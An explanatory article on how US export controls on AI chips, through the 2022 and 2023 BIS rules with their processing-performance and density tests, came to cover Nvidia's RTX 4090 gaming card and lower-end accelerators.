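# How US export controls on AI chips came to cover gaming graphics cards and lower-end accelerators

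## What do US export controls on AI chips cover, and what did the first version measure?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the US government's permission before sending certain high-performance processors to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS issued the first set, which targeted China, on 7 October 2022 and replaced its central test a year later. Since then, it has classified chips mainly by two calculated numbers, total processing performance and performance density. The controls have come to cover some products that few people think of as AI hardware, including the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells for playing video games.

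### Licences, lists and destinations

An export licence is a permit to send a particular product to a particular recipient. Most goods leave the United States without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a BIS press release, notes that this power extends to some goods made abroad. This matters for chips because Nvidia designs its processors in California and has them made in Asia. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, told exporters in a briefing on the first rule that it would also apply to foreign-made chips, through a "foreign direct product rule" (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).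 Roughly, a foreign direct product rule applies US law to a chip if US software or equipment was used to make it.

To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter looks it up in the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by type and often by performance. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, as opposed to software or know-how. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip. Entry 3A090 sets technical limits rather than naming the A100 or any other model. Companies compare their own chips with these limits, and a chip that meets them is covered even if BIS has never reviewed it. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling.

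Chips that don't meet the criteria for 3A090 can still fall under a lower entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October 2022, created one for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, which ordinary graphics cards easily exceed. That entry required a licence for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not for an ordinary sale to China.

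BIS can also act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a named product now needs a licence. Nvidia and AMD disclosed in late August 2022 that they had received such letters. At the October briefing, Kendler was asked about the chips the two companies had publicly named, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. She would not comment on whether the letters existed, but she confirmed that the published rule now governed.

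That rule took effect before the public could comment on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this an interim final rule, meaning that the controls start at once and the agency revises them afterwards. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the BIS rule that revised the first one, reports 43 public comments on 78 topics. It also answers the complaint that BIS had moved too fast, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That argument is fair, but acting first left BIS with a test that it had to rewrite within a year.

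Whether a listed chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. In 2022, chips listed under 3A090 needed one for China and Hong Kong. The 2023 revision added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. BIS also treats applications differently depending on the destination. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for the rest of the newly covered countries.

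The buyer's headquarters matters because a company can buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, and BIS cited credible open-source reporting that Chinese firms were doing so. From November 2023, a controlled chip therefore needed a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to CSET, an application to ship Nvidia's H100 to the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, would probably succeed, while an application to ship it to Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary would probably fail.

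### What a graphics processor does

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Games created the demand for GPUs. A game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles. To draw the scene from the player's position, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every corner by a matrix, a small grid of numbers that encodes rotation, distance and perspective. It then calculates a colour for each of several million pixels, and repeats all of this sixty or more times a second. Hardly any of these calculations has to wait for another, so thousands of small arithmetic units can share the work.

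Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of learned weights, and in a large language model these matrices have thousands of rows and columns. Training means running large amounts of text or images through the layers and adjusting the weights after each batch. Since 2017 Nvidia has built special units, called tensor cores, that do little besides multiply small matrices. Its gaming cards have had them since 2018 and use them to run a neural network that enlarges and sharpens the picture. The tensor cores on a gaming card can also run or train a language model.

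Designing a large chip costs so much that Nvidia sells one design to several markets. Its AD102 design is used in the RTX 4090 for gamers, the RTX 6000 Ada for engineers' and film studios' workstations, and the L40 for servers. The workstation and server cards have twice the memory of the gaming card, and the server card has no fan because the server blows air through it. The number of arithmetic units switched on also varies slightly among the cards. The chips at the top of the range, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, are separate designs for data centres and have no gaming version.

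Five quantities recur in the rules and in the arguments about them. The A100 is the example here because the first rule seems to have been written with it in mind.

| Quantity | What it measures | Nvidia A100 | Part of the October 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | Additions and multiplications at peak speed | 312 trillion (at 16 bits) | Yes |
| Bit length | Binary digits per number; shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process | 16 | Yes |
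| Die area | Surface of the piece of silicon | 826 square millimetres | No |
| Memory bandwidth | Rate of traffic between the chip and its own memory | 1,555 gigabytes per second (40-gigabyte version) | No |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Rate of traffic between the chip and other chips | 600 gigabytes per second | Yes |

### The test of October 2022

Entry 3A090 took effect on 21 October 2022 with two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

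- operations per second (in trillions) × bit length ≥ 4,800
- interconnect bandwidth ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

With small changes of definition, the first product became "total processing performance" in the 2023 rule. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so a limit on raw speed alone would depend on which bit length the manufacturer quoted. Multiplying by bit length puts the speeds on one scale. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give 4,992. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one is used.

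The rule used a chip's theoretical maximum speed, with every unit working at once, and assumed this to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. It did not count the speedup from sparsity, a feature that skips zeros and lets Nvidia advertise double the speed. An exporter could therefore classify a chip from its data sheet without testing it. Even so, exporters complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry, and a year later BIS conceded that the calculation was ambiguous.

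The interconnect condition added up traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, but excluded traffic with volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor. Faster memory therefore did not bring a chip any closer to the limit. The condition also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by slowing a fast chip with a software limit that the customer might remove.

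The A100 exceeds the performance limit by 4 per cent and meets the interconnect limit exactly. BIS very probably set the limits to cover a chip it already wanted to restrict, which fits Kendler's remark that the measures applied only to the most advanced chips that existed at the time.

Interconnect speed matters because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, which must combine their results after each batch before starting the next. A slow connection leaves their arithmetic units idle. EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, read the interconnect condition as an attempt to confine the controls to chips meant for networking in data centres and supercomputers. The condition left gaming cards outside the controls. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that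 same October, exceeded the arithmetic threshold of 4,800, but it connects to other chips only through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at roughly a tenth of the interconnect limit.

BIS stated its aim as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and listed nuclear weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance among the uses it had in mind. Kendler said the United States had previously tried to stay some distance ahead of its competitors in such technologies, and now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". When an exporter asked her which definition of artificial intelligence the rule relied on, she replied that it relied on none, only on the technical parameters of the chip. The test for a listed chip used two figures from its data sheet, although the rule's purpose concerned what Chinese users might do with it.

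### The A800 and the H800

The rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could make a chip exportable by changing it to fail one of them. On 7 November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling such a chip, the A800, in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported effort by a US chip company to make an advanced processor for China that complied with the new rules. The A800 differed from the A100 only in its interconnect, which Nvidia had cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Its processing performance score under the rule was still 4,992. In a statement printed in full in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*,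 Nvidia said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", evidently in reply to the word "programmable" in the rule. Nvidia had openly designed the chip to stay within the limits BIS had published.

The H800 followed in the spring of 2023 and did the same for the newer H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* relays a Reuters report that Nvidia had cut the interconnect speed by about half. Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences, but confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, were using the chip. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed at the short bit lengths that neural networks use. The server version performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, more than three times the performance limit.

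ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* reports that Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, considered the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that rely on thousands of chips. The size of the slowdown depends on how much time the chips spend waiting for data from each other. At 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, each exchange takes 50 per cent longer. By a rough calculation, a job therefore takes 5 per cent longer if the chips spend a tenth of their time waiting, and 20 per cent longer if they spend four tenths. Engineers can reduce the waiting by sending data while the chips compute. The slower link also mainly connects chips within one server, and traffic between servers uses separate network equipment that the A800 did not change. Lam was speaking within weeks of the launch, when there was little experience with the chip.

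BIS concluded the opposite in its 2023 rule, saying it had learned that chips below the first limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It credited press reporting, public comments and the intelligence community but gave no measurements, so an outsider cannot check how close the capability was. Still, the arithmetic above and the interest of the three Chinese companies support BIS's view.

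The drafters of the 2023 rule could have lowered the interconnect limit, but Nvidia had just shown how quickly it could slow a chip's link to comply. They dropped the limit instead. BIS said so in its announcement, although in one reply to a commenter in the rule itself, it still claims that it "retains this parameter". Without the limit, the A800 and the H800 could no longer avoid the controls by having a slower link. But the limit had also been the only thing keeping fast gaming cards out of 3A090, and the RTX 4090 was over the threshold for arithmetic speed too.

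## How do the 2023 formulas sort chips?

The second version of the chip test took effect on 17 November 2023. It sorts chips by two calculated numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and by whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Depending on the result, an exporter may need an ordinary licence for China, may only have to notify BIS before shipping, or may be able to disregard entry 3A090.

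### Total processing performance

The technical notes to 3A090 give this formula:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

"MacTOPS" is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of weights consists almost entirely of these steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 to match their figures. TPP is therefore usually the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

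The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked out this definition of total processing performance (TPP) with one of its technical advisory committees to settle what counts as an operation, which the 2022 rule had left open. It had decided that a clearer text would help exporters more than a manual. The definition is now also used outside export licensing. GOMSA (2026), a customs broker, reproduces an import text of January 2026 that contains the same calculation. BIS has amended 3A090 since 2023, including a correction in February 2025 after it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), but it has kept TPP. When BIS changed how it reviews some licence applications for China, it again took its definition of TPP from the notes to 3A090 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

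As under the 2022 rule, the highest result across bit lengths counts. The A100's 4,992 comes from its speed at 16 bits. At 64 bits, which many physics simulations need, it does 19.5 trillion operations per second, which gives only 1,248. If a chip multiplies two numbers of different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length. Engineers sometimes store a model's weights in 4 bits to save memory and multiply them by 16-bit inputs, and a chip that multiplies them directly counts as working at 16 bits.

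TPP still leaves out sparsity, so exporters use a chip's speed for dense matrices, as CSET explains. To reach the sparse speed on Nvidia's chips, a developer has to prune a network so that two of every four weights are zero, which is seldom done in training runs. The dense figure is therefore closer to what someone training a model would get.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. According to CSET, this area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise from the surface of the silicon rather than lying flat. Manufacturers typically use them at 16 nanometres and below. Older dies with flat transistors are cheap, and BIS presumably excluded them because a manufacturer could otherwise lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of old silicon that did very little.

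In a briefing on 6 November 2023, Thea Kendler, the BIS official who had presented the first rule, clarified that the density calculation uses the whole area of a logic die, including its caches (the small stores of data beside the arithmetic units). It excludes separate stacks of memory in the same package. If it had included them, Nvidia could have lowered a chip's density by adding memory, which would also have made the chip more useful for AI.

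A manufacturer cannot get around the limits by dividing a processor into pieces, either. CSET notes that exporters calculate both numbers at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 200 square millimetres falls outside the limits on its own, but two of them on one board have a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 7.5, so the board needs a licence.

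### The two tiers

Entry 3A090 has an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. A chip can enter each of them in two ways.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the upper tier covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and the lower tier covers weaker ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. A chip with a TPP under 1,600 is in neither tier, whatever its performance density.

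The density limits are easier to picture as minimum sizes. For any given TPP, a chip has to be large enough to bring its density below the limit:

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Area needed to avoid 3A090.a | Area needed to avoid both tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Over 270 mm² | Over 500 mm² |
| 2,399 | Over 405 mm² | Over 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | Over 405 mm² | Over 1,500 mm² |
| 4,799 | Over 811 mm² | Over 2,999 mm² |

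The die area a chip needs to stay out of both tiers doubles at a TPP of 2,400, where the performance density limit falls from 3.2 to 1.6. The machines that print advanced chips can expose roughly 850 square millimetres at a time, so a single die of conventional design can be large enough at a TPP of 2,399 but not at 2,400. At 2,400 and above, the manufacturer would have to combine two or more large dies, and much of their area would add nothing to the chip's processing performance. A company that wants to sell a data-centre chip in China without asking BIS therefore has good reason to stay just below 2,400, as Nvidia later did with the H20.

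### The data-centre test

A note to 3A090 removes a chip from both tiers, whatever its density, if its TPP is under 4,800 and its manufacturer neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, which puts it in the upper tier if the manufacturer sells it for servers. The same chip is in neither tier if the manufacturer designed and marketed it only for games.

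The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it added the note to keep the wider limits from catching more and more chips from outside the data centre. Gaming chips get faster and denser with each generation, and without the note many ordinary ones would already have been in the upper tier. But the note does not protect gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and because that threshold is fixed, the note covers a shrinking share of the market as chips improve. BIS said it might need to re-evaluate its parameters over time.

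A chip "designed or marketed" for data centres counts as a data-centre chip, so marketing alone is enough. CSET expects officials and lawyers to look for features specific to data centres, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and to read the manufacturer's press releases and data sheets. A manufacturer that recommends a gaming chip for servers in a brochure could bring the chip under the lower limits without changing the hardware.

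The wording is hard to apply to chips with several uses. Entry 3A090 classifies integrated circuits, but companies mostly advertise finished products. Nvidia uses its AD102 design in both a gaming card and a server card. Read literally, the rule might treat AD102 as a data-centre chip wherever it is used, because of the server card. CSET instead assesses each product separately and treats the RTX 4090 as a gaming chip. That reading seems more sensible, since otherwise the note would do little to help a company that reuses its designs.

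The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that the boundary was rough. It asked the public how to define chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres more precisely, and how to adjust the parameters to cover only chips that raised concerns about training large AI systems. By asking the second question, BIS came close to conceding that the rule also covered other chips. CSET, which classified more than 100 chips under the new limits, concluded that it did, citing fast gaming chips and slower data-centre chips in particular.

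In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS announced an exemption for "chips for consumer applications". Further down, it listed a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips", so that it could see where they were going and prevent misuse. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the first might have concluded that every gaming card was exempt.

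### The whole test in order

An exporter can classify a chip by answering these questions in order. "Notice" means the exporter may use Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception described at the end of this section.

1. Did the manufacturer design or market the chip for data centres? If yes, go to question 3.
2. Is its TPP 4,800 or more? If yes, it is in 3A090.a, with notice. If no, it is in neither tier.
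3. Is its TPP 4,800 or more? If yes, it is in 3A090.a and needs an ordinary licence.
4. Is its TPP 1,600 or more? If no, it is in neither tier.
5. Is its performance density 5.92 or more? If yes, it is in 3A090.a and needs an ordinary licence.
6. Is its performance density 3.2 or more? If yes, it is in 3A090.b, with notice.
7. Is its TPP 2,400 or more and its performance density 1.6 or more? If yes, it is in 3A090.b, with notice. If no, it is in neither tier.

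Whether a particular shipment needs permission still depends on the destination and the buyer.

### The A100 and the H100

Nvidia sells the A100 for data centres, and the chip's TPP of 4,992 is above 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a and needs an ordinary licence. Its density would also have put it there, because the die measures 826 square millimetres and 4,992 divided by 826 is 6.04, about 2 per cent above the limit of 5.92. BIS probably had the A100 in mind when it chose the density limit too.

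The A100 exceeds the thresholds so narrowly that a small change would move it to the lower tier. It has 108 active blocks of arithmetic units. If Nvidia switched off five of them, the chip would lose less than 5 per cent of its speed, TPP would fall to about 4,760, and density would fall to 5.76. To supply a customer in China, a seller could then send BIS a notice, which it might accept, instead of applying for a licence that BIS presumes it will deny.

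The H100 is far above the limits. The server version does about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The slower version, which plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, has a TPP of about 12,100. The H800 is in the same tier.

Some press tables give the H100 only half this TPP. The mistake is easy to make because Nvidia lists speeds differently for the A100 and the H100. For the A100, it lists the dense speed first, then the sparse speed. For the H100, it lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, and notes in a footnote that both include sparsity. Dense speeds are half as high, so 1,979 trillion is both the H100's sparse speed at 16 bits and its dense speed at 8 bits. Someone who mistakes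 the dense 8-bit speed for a sparse one will halve it again and get a TPP of 7,916.

The error does not affect the H100's licence, because the resulting TPP of 7,916 is still above the 4,800 threshold. But it distorts comparisons with other chips and can change a slower chip's classification. Halving the A100's dense speed in the same way would give a TPP of 2,496 and a density of 3.02, which would wrongly place the chip in 3A090.b.

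### Many small chips instead of a few large ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect limit after Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 to comply with it. In its press release, BIS attributed the new parameters to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would have been a weak replacement because customers could have bought more chips. BIS said it added a density parameter to stop them from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched the restricted ones.

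If a TPP of 4,800 were the only limit, Nvidia could use the H100's technology to make a chip of 240 square millimetres and sell it freely. At the same density as the H100, its TPP would be about 4,670. Matching the arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s would take about 3,400 of these chips, containing the same total amount of silicon. The customer would have to buy more circuit boards and cables and would lose some time while the chips exchanged data, but a well-funded laboratory could manage that.

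Under the 2023 limits, the small chip needs a licence because its density is far above 5.92. Nvidia could shrink it further, to a TPP just under 1,600 on about 82 square millimetres, but the customer would need almost 10,000 of them to match 1,000 H100s. Or Nvidia could build a large, slow chip, with a TPP just under 2,400 on a little more than 750 square millimetres. The customer would need about 6,600 of those, containing roughly six times as much silicon as the H100s. Either way, the customer can still assemble the computing power, at a much higher price. The calculation covers only arithmetic, and other features, such as fast memory, may make up for some of the difference.

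CSET gives a second reason for the density limits. It thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but did not want to catch gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, as the lower threshold alone would have done. For example, Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, does 125 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,000. Its die measures 815 square millimetres, so its density is only 2.45 and it falls in neither tier. A newer data-centre chip with the same TPP on a 300-square-millimetre die would have a density of 6.67 and fall in the upper tier.

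The two chips can do the same number of calculations per second, but they differ in cost because a denser chip generally uses a newer manufacturing process and less electricity for the same work. CSET therefore calls density a proxy for how advanced a chip is. It's a reasonable proxy if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training large models cheaply, but restricting chips by density does less to prevent that training altogether, as long as developers can find enough old chips and pay for the power.

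The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still open to allowing chips with restricted communication. It asked for hardware designs that would let a limited group of chips work together but keep them out of larger clusters, and said it might exempt such products from 3A090. In its example, a product could contain up to 256 accelerators with fast links among themselves. Traffic with anything outside the group could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction, compared with 600 gigabytes per second for a single A100. The chips would identify each other by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. This would be stricter than the 2022 limit, under which a customer could still connect thousands of slightly slower A800s. BIS wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, and asked how long they would take to develop and what they would cost.

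### Notice instead of a licence

Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) lets exporters ship some 3A090 chips without an ordinary licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced it under a heading about "consumer-grade" chips with AI capabilities, but it also covers the data-centre chips in 3A090.b. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a are not eligible. Eligible consumer chips have a TPP of 4,800 or more, because 3A090 doesn't cover slower ones. Computers and circuit boards that contain an eligible chip can also qualify.

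For a sale to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter needs a written purchase order, unless it is sending commercial samples. It notifies BIS through the agency's online licensing system before the first shipment, and one notice covers all later shipments under the same order. BIS and the other export control agencies have 25 calendar days to review the notice. On the twenty-fifth day, the exporter can look up the decision online. If the agencies object, the exporter must apply for an ordinary licence. Otherwise, it receives a confirmation number to enter in its export filing.

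BIS published no criteria for objecting, so CSET describes NAC, for these destinations, as an expedited licence with an unknown review standard. That seems fair, because an exporter cannot ship while the notice is pending and cannot tell from the rule what the answer will be. NAC's advantages over an ordinary application are a fixed deadline and the absence of a published presumption of denial.

Most of the other controls still apply when an exporter uses NAC. The exporter cannot use it for military customers or purposes, or to supply a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations for which exporters need a specific licence.

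Exporters don't have to notify BIS when they send eligible chips to destinations other than the embargoed countries and Macau, even if the buyer is headquartered in one of those places. CSET gives the examples of a gaming chip sent to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu and another sent to a British subsidiary of ByteDance. Neither sale requires a licence, though a data-centre chip from the upper tier would need one in both cases. BIS also doesn't require another notice when an eligible chip is transferred within China. BIS said it wanted the notices to give it more visibility into shipments of high-end gaming chips, but they cover only sales that exporters declare as going to an embargoed country or Macau.

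## Why did the RTX 4090 need permission when the RTX 4080 did not?

The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. The RTX 4080, the next card down when Nvidia launched both in late 2022, has a TPP of about 3,119. Both exceed the performance density limit of 5.92, so both would need an ordinary licence for China if Nvidia sold them for data centres. The RTX 4080 stays out of entry 3A090 only because of the note that exempts chips made for other markets with a TPP below 4,800. The RTX 4090 is over that limit, so the note does not exempt it.

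### The two cards on the data sheet

In its technical paper on the chip designs behind the RTX 40 series, Nvidia gives the RTX 4090 a speed of 660.6 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 5,284.8, and the speeds at 16 bits (330.3 trillion) and 4 bits (1,321.2 trillion) give the same result. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 608.5 square millimetres gives a density of about 8.7. The RTX 4080 has a speed of 389.9 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and a die area of 378.6 square millimetres, so its TPP is 3,119 and its density is about 8.2.

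The paper's headline figure for the RTX 4090, "over 1.3 petaflops", mistakenly includes sparsity. An exporter who did the same for the RTX 4080 would use 779.8 trillion operations per second instead of 389.9 trillion, get a TPP of 6,238 and wrongly conclude that the card needed permission.

Nvidia also lists a second, slower 16-bit speed for the RTX 4090. The card reaches 330.3 trillion operations per second when it keeps its running totals in 16 bits, but only 165.2 trillion when it keeps them in 32 bits. Developers usually choose 32 bits for training because rounding errors in the totals add up. The slower speed would give a TPP of 2,643 on its own, but it doesn't affect the card's classification because the TPP formula uses the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies, not of the total, and takes the highest result.

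The RTX 4090's TPP is 6 per cent higher than the A100's, but it is slower at a common kind of training arithmetic that uses 16-bit numbers and 32-bit totals. The A100 does 312 trillion of these operations per second, and the RTX 4090 does little more than half as many. The RTX 4090 is faster at 8 bits, which is more useful for running a finished model than for training one.

### What the consumer note exempts

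The same calculation for older cards gives an idea of how much difference the note makes. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes. The last column gives the tier each card would fall into if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centres.

| Gaming card | TPP | Die area | Density | Tier without the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | 1,822 | 754 mm² | 2.4 | Neither |
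| RTX 3080 Ti (2021) | 2,182 | 628.4 mm² | 3.5 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 3090 Ti (2022) | 2,560 | 628.4 mm² | 4.1 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 4080 (2022) | 3,119 | 378.6 mm² | 8.2 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 608.5 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a |

Density doubled between the RTX 3090 Ti and the RTX 4080, mainly because Nvidia moved production from an 8-nanometre process at Samsung to a more advanced one at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The RTX 4080's density is also well above the A100's 6.04. Density works here as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since the RTX 4080 is made on a newer process than the A100. But a density limit based on the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, would have covered a gaming card launched two years later if BIS had not written the exemption.

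BIS had a good reason to set a performance ceiling for the exemption. Without one, a manufacturer could put a processor as fast as the H100 on a card with a monitor socket, market it to gamers and sell it in China without permission. The specific limit is harder to defend, because BIS reused one it had apparently based on the A100 instead of working out a separate one for gaming cards.

Official descriptions of the rule did not quite fit the RTX 4090 either. Export Compliance Daily reported that the Biden administration considered consumer chips, including those for gaming, no risk to national security. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the notification requirement as one for chips "with performance just below the restricted threshold". That fits the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b, but the RTX 4090 is 10 per cent above the threshold. *Semiconductor and Advanced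 Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, likewise introduces Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) as an exception for consumer-grade chips "below the restricted thresholds", but then lists chips outside the data centre with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

### Four weeks' warning

In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 October 2023, the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia (2023) named seven products that it expected to need a licence. The RTX 4090 was the only gaming card among them. The company said it did not expect a meaningful effect on its near-term results, because demand elsewhere was so strong.

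Six days later the government brought the date forward for products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* called it unclear whether the RTX 4090 was included. The data-centre condition suggests that it was not. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* supports this reading, since it lists the RTX 4090 among the products covered by the new rule but only the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as subject to the earlier date.

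Until 16 November, exporters could therefore keep sending RTX 4090s to China without notifying BIS. BIS had justified acting before public comment by arguing that a delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile. It accepted that risk for a month with the gaming card but closed the gap within a week for the fastest data-centre chips, which suggests it considered the RTX 4090 much less urgent.

### Notice in law and in practice

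From 17 November, the RTX 4090 could still be exported to China under the NAC exception if the agencies did not object to the notice. The exception, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, excludes only the data-centre products in 3A090.a.

This route does not seem to have worked in practice. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia (2024) said that NAC "has not resulted in approvals for exports of products to customers in China". It also said it had received no licences to ship its restricted products there, and it listed the RTX 4090 among them. Nvidia did not say in that passage which products it had notified BIS about. BIS may have objected to a notice for the RTX 4090, or Nvidia may have sent notices only for data-centre cards such as the L40, which also qualified because it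 falls in 3A090.b.

Nvidia's statement in the report that no approvals had come through is probably reliable, though it covers only the first two or three months of the exception. A company that misstates facts in such a report risks legal action from its investors, and Nvidia had little to gain by denying approvals that BIS could easily confirm. Still, Nvidia made its statements in a section on business risks, where companies tend to stress obstacles, and it openly criticized the controls, complaining of a "closed process that does not have clear standards".

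The notice procedure is also a poor fit for gaming cards. *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limits each notice to one final recipient and one end user, and BIS returns notices that name more. BIS also asks for the product's TPP and density, and for a data sheet or similar document that shows whether the manufacturer markets it for data centres or consumers. An exporter can provide all this for a server card that a known company has ordered. But gaming cards pass from the manufacturer to a distributor, then to shops, and then to thousands of people the manufacturer doesn't know. If "end user" means the person who plays the games, a retail shipment cannot meet the one-user limit. If BIS accepted a distributor as the end user, it would learn very little from the notice about where the cards ended up, which was what it had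 wanted to know.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) license exception to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which could at first receive gaming cards without notice. In a correction to the rule, BIS split the exception in two and added references to companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. By November 2024, NAC applied to buyers "wherever located" if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in China.

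No public record shows exactly when Nvidia last sent an RTX 4090 to a Chinese customer. Unless the company had a licence or an approval under NAC, its lawful direct sales must have ended by 17 November 2023. Cards already in China could stay on sale.

### The Chinese market at the end of 2023

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in China at 12,999 yuan in October 2022. In late October 2023, the press reported asking prices of around 20,000 yuan, with some sellers asking far more. Asking prices are weak evidence of what customers paid, and some retailers had withdrawn their listings. Still, a rise of about half in the weeks after the announcement is consistent with buyers expecting supply to stop.

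Some buyers wanted the RTX 4090 for servers. In November 2023, technology news sites published photographs of Chinese workshops converting the cards. Workers removed the graphics chip and its memory from the gaming board, soldered them to a smaller board and attached a different cooler. An ordinary RTX 4090 takes up three or more expansion slots, and its large fans blow hot air around inside the case, which is fine for one card but not for eight in a row. The converted cards were two slots thick and had a single fan that pushed the air out at the back, so a server could hold several side by side. Sellers later offered versions with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount and the same as Nvidia's L40 server card.

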